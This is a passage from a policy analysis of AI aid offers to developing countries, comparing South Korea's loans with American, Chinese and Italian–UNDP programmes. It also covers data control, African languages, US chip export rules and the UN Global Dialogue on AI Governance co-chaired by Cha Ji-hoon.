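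NextAV, a Tunisian company supported by the hub's computing programme, uses AI to sharpen public satellite images. Terna, which runs Italy's electricity grid, is testing whether the images can help it design and monitor power lines and other infrastructure. An African company is supplying technology to a European one, the reverse of most aid for AI. However, the trial is based on Terna's needs, so it shows that a Tunisian firm can win a foreign customer but is much weaker evidence about access to AI in Tunisia.

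The hub's model is limited because start-ups need customers who can pay, and a village school may never be able to. But its grants and investments don't leave governments with loans to repay, and African firms keep what they build.

| | South Korea | United States | China | Italy and UNDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is supplied** | Loans for AI projects, policy advice, training, small grants | Commercial AI systems, with some volunteers | Training, research partnerships, open models | Investment, computing and business partners |
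| **Who pays** | Borrowers repay cheap loans; South Korea pays the subsidy and grants | Buyers, sometimes with federal loans | WAICO's funding not announced | The hub and its partners; sums not announced |
| **Whose models and chips** | Korean systems; chip supplier for the first loan not announced | Mainly American | Chinese open models; chips not specified | Partners' own models; chips not specified |
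| **Main conditions** | Korean suppliers probably favoured | No suppliers or models from countries of concern | No purchase rules announced | Works through companies |
| **Delivered by early December 2026** | One World Bank centre, one approved grant project, one signed loan | 33 packages on the menu | Founding agreement with 29 countries, a scholar programme | Several company projects, including DeepLeaf |

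### What developing countries ask for

Governments have been fairly consistent about what they want. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, ended with a summary that called for building capacity, "not access alone". CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* highlights developing countries' need to be able to develop, shape and govern AI, with more investment in computing, data, skills and institutions. Although the summary covers what all participants discussed, not just what poor countries asked for, it closely matches what African officials told South Korea in September.

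**Control of data** is the demand donors can most easily promise to meet. The White House says that countries using American AI can "keep sensitive data within their borders". Storing data at home helps, but outsiders may still be able to read it. Under a 2018 law, US authorities with a warrant can make an American company hand over data it controls, even from a server abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends putting infrastructure in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a machine works on it. Together, these measures would protect a country's records better than local storage alone.

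A country gets the most control when its own staff run an open model on its own computers. It can do this with Chinese companies' models, or with American and Korean ones that have suitable licences. The Dodoma institute could eventually train Tanzanians to do this work. However, the loan for the institute also pays for a Korean cloud system, and nobody has published the rules for the data on it.

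**Local languages** get less attention. None of the five layers in the American packages has to support a language that the buyer's citizens speak. Of the four, only the Rome hub mentions language prominently, with UNDP listing language and voice technology among its fields. Masakhane, a network of language researchers across Africa, already builds data and models for African languages with people who speak them. It needs money, computing and long-term jobs for its members more than a foreign product.

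South Korea could be more useful here than its lists of projects suggest. Its engineers have built good models for a language other than English, and they know how to collect text, test for mistakes and adapt a foreign model. Some of that experience would carry over to Swahili. But Korean has an enormous amount of text online, while many African languages have little, so people have to record and transcribe speech before engineers can do much.

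The American programme allows **open models** but excludes Chinese ones, which many developers in poorer countries already use. The rule covers what the consortium supplies, so a ministry could presumably still install a Chinese model separately, at its own expense and without the consortium's support. South Korea has announced no such ban, and a clause in each loan agreement could guarantee that borrowers are free to choose their models.

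### Whether South Korea's offer is different

South Korean officials say their country is a good partner because it went from receiving aid to giving it within living memory, and because other countries can work with it on AI without depending on the United States or China.

South Korea's history as a borrower is less distinctive than it sounds, because China also borrowed heavily from the World Bank and Japan while it was growing. South Korea stands out more because it never had an empire and has few means of coercing other countries now. Italy, by contrast, once ruled Libya, Eritrea and much of Somalia, and the United States can cut a country off from advanced chips. A borrower that falls out with South Korea risks losing a lender and a supplier, which would be unpleasant but survivable.

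A claim of independence from the United States is much harder to defend, because South Korea's own AI for Everyone services run on chips from Nvidia, an American company. Several Korean start-ups design AI processors, but the country still relies mainly on Nvidia for large systems.

In November 2026 the US government set out a new rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The rule also covers re-exports, so a Korean company that wanted to install Nvidia servers in Jakarta as part of a K-AI package would need US permission. An American company building its own data centre there would be exempt if it met certain reporting requirements. Tanzania is not on the list, but the commerce secretary can add countries to it.

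South Korea depends much less on foreign models. SK Telecom, LG and others have built their own large models, and a buyer who distrusts both American and Chinese suppliers may value a third source. But even the science minister rates Korean services somewhat below the best foreign ones, and a foreign government could download an open Chinese or American model for free. Korean models will have to compete on support, price or suitability for particular tasks.

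The K-AI package's commercial aim further weakens the claim and makes South Korea's offer more like the American programme than the Rome hub. The main difference is that the United States mostly helps its companies find buyers, while South Korea also offers poor buyers very easy loans to pay for the purchases. Such loans are very valuable to a country like Tanzania, even if the contracts go to Korean firms.

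The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) mentions South Korea's goal of becoming a top-three AI power, which would place it just behind the United States and China.

Korea's clearest limit is money. The EDCF plans to lend $5.91 billion over three years, and its first AI loan comes to less than $3 for each Tanzanian. Qatar's chip deal would be more than three times the EDCF's three-year total even if it cost only $20 billion, the least that "tens of billions" could mean. Qatar is buying rather than receiving aid, so the comparison doesn't measure generosity, but it does show how little computing a Korean aid programme could pay for.

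South Korea can therefore reasonably claim to be a useful alternative lender, but its claim to be independent is fairly weak. It could strengthen that claim by designing projects that run on several makers' chips and choosing work that needs little computing. Advice on digital records or a tutor that runs on basic phones would also reach more people per dollar than a data centre.

### What the UN Global Dialogue can decide

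On 16 October 2026, four days before the finance minister's speech, the president of the UN General Assembly named South Korea's ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, and Saint Kitts and Nevis's ambassador, Mutryce Agatha Williams, as co-chairs of the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Cha Ji-hoon is not Cha Ji-ho, the lawmaker who helped to plan the Global AI Hub. The meeting takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

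The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 as a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* lists subjects including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source AI. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate and that officials intend it to complement existing efforts rather than centralise them.

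A separate scientific panel of 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, supplies evidence. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The panel was due to present its preliminary report on the first day in Geneva (United Nations (2026)). An independent account of what AI systems can do and where they fail may be the most useful thing the process produces for a government without AI specialists.

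The Dialogue can't make binding decisions. It can't order a rich country to pay for computers, set the terms of a Korean loan or make a company open its model. It also can't require safety tests before a release or stop a dangerous system. Its main product is the co-chairs' summary of where views converged.

Time is also short. If each of the 193 member states spoke for five minutes, their statements alone would take 16 hours, more than two normal days of UN meetings. The United States also opposes anything stronger. In India, Kratsios called on countries to reject global governance of AI, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would hold back its use.

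A non-binding agreement can still have some effect. If the summary included a recommendation that donors publish the terms of AI loans, or that buyers receive safety test results in a language their officials can read, a small ministry could quote it in negotiations. Countries could also agree to share reports of AI failures, which would have helped the Nigerian clinics whose software recommended too many tests. These steps cost little, and a government can adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

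A poor country that imports a powerful AI system but has nobody to test it takes on the risks along with the benefits, and can do little about a fault except complain to the supplier. IFP suggests that American packages include the means for buyers to evaluate the systems themselves. The New York meeting could recommend the same to every exporter, including South Korea.

As co-chair, Cha leads the preparations with Williams and will have some influence over which ideas reach the agenda. South Korea had already worked with Kenya on this subject, hosting a discussion in February where participants widely agreed that the UN should provide an inclusive forum (*Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026)). In November, more than 100 people attended the first consultation for the New York meeting, and Cha has begun collecting member states' views, according to Edaily's *韓 주재 유엔 'AI 글로벌 대화'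 준비 시동…첫 협의에 100여명 참석* (2026).

The post also creates a conflict of interest, because Cha has to represent all the members fairly while his government seeks UN agencies for its hub and customers for its AI companies. Sharing the chair with a small island state should help, and so will having many governments watching. The agenda will be a practical test of his fairness, because if borrowers get time to discuss tied loans and dependence on a single supplier, South Korea will be among the donors that have to answer.
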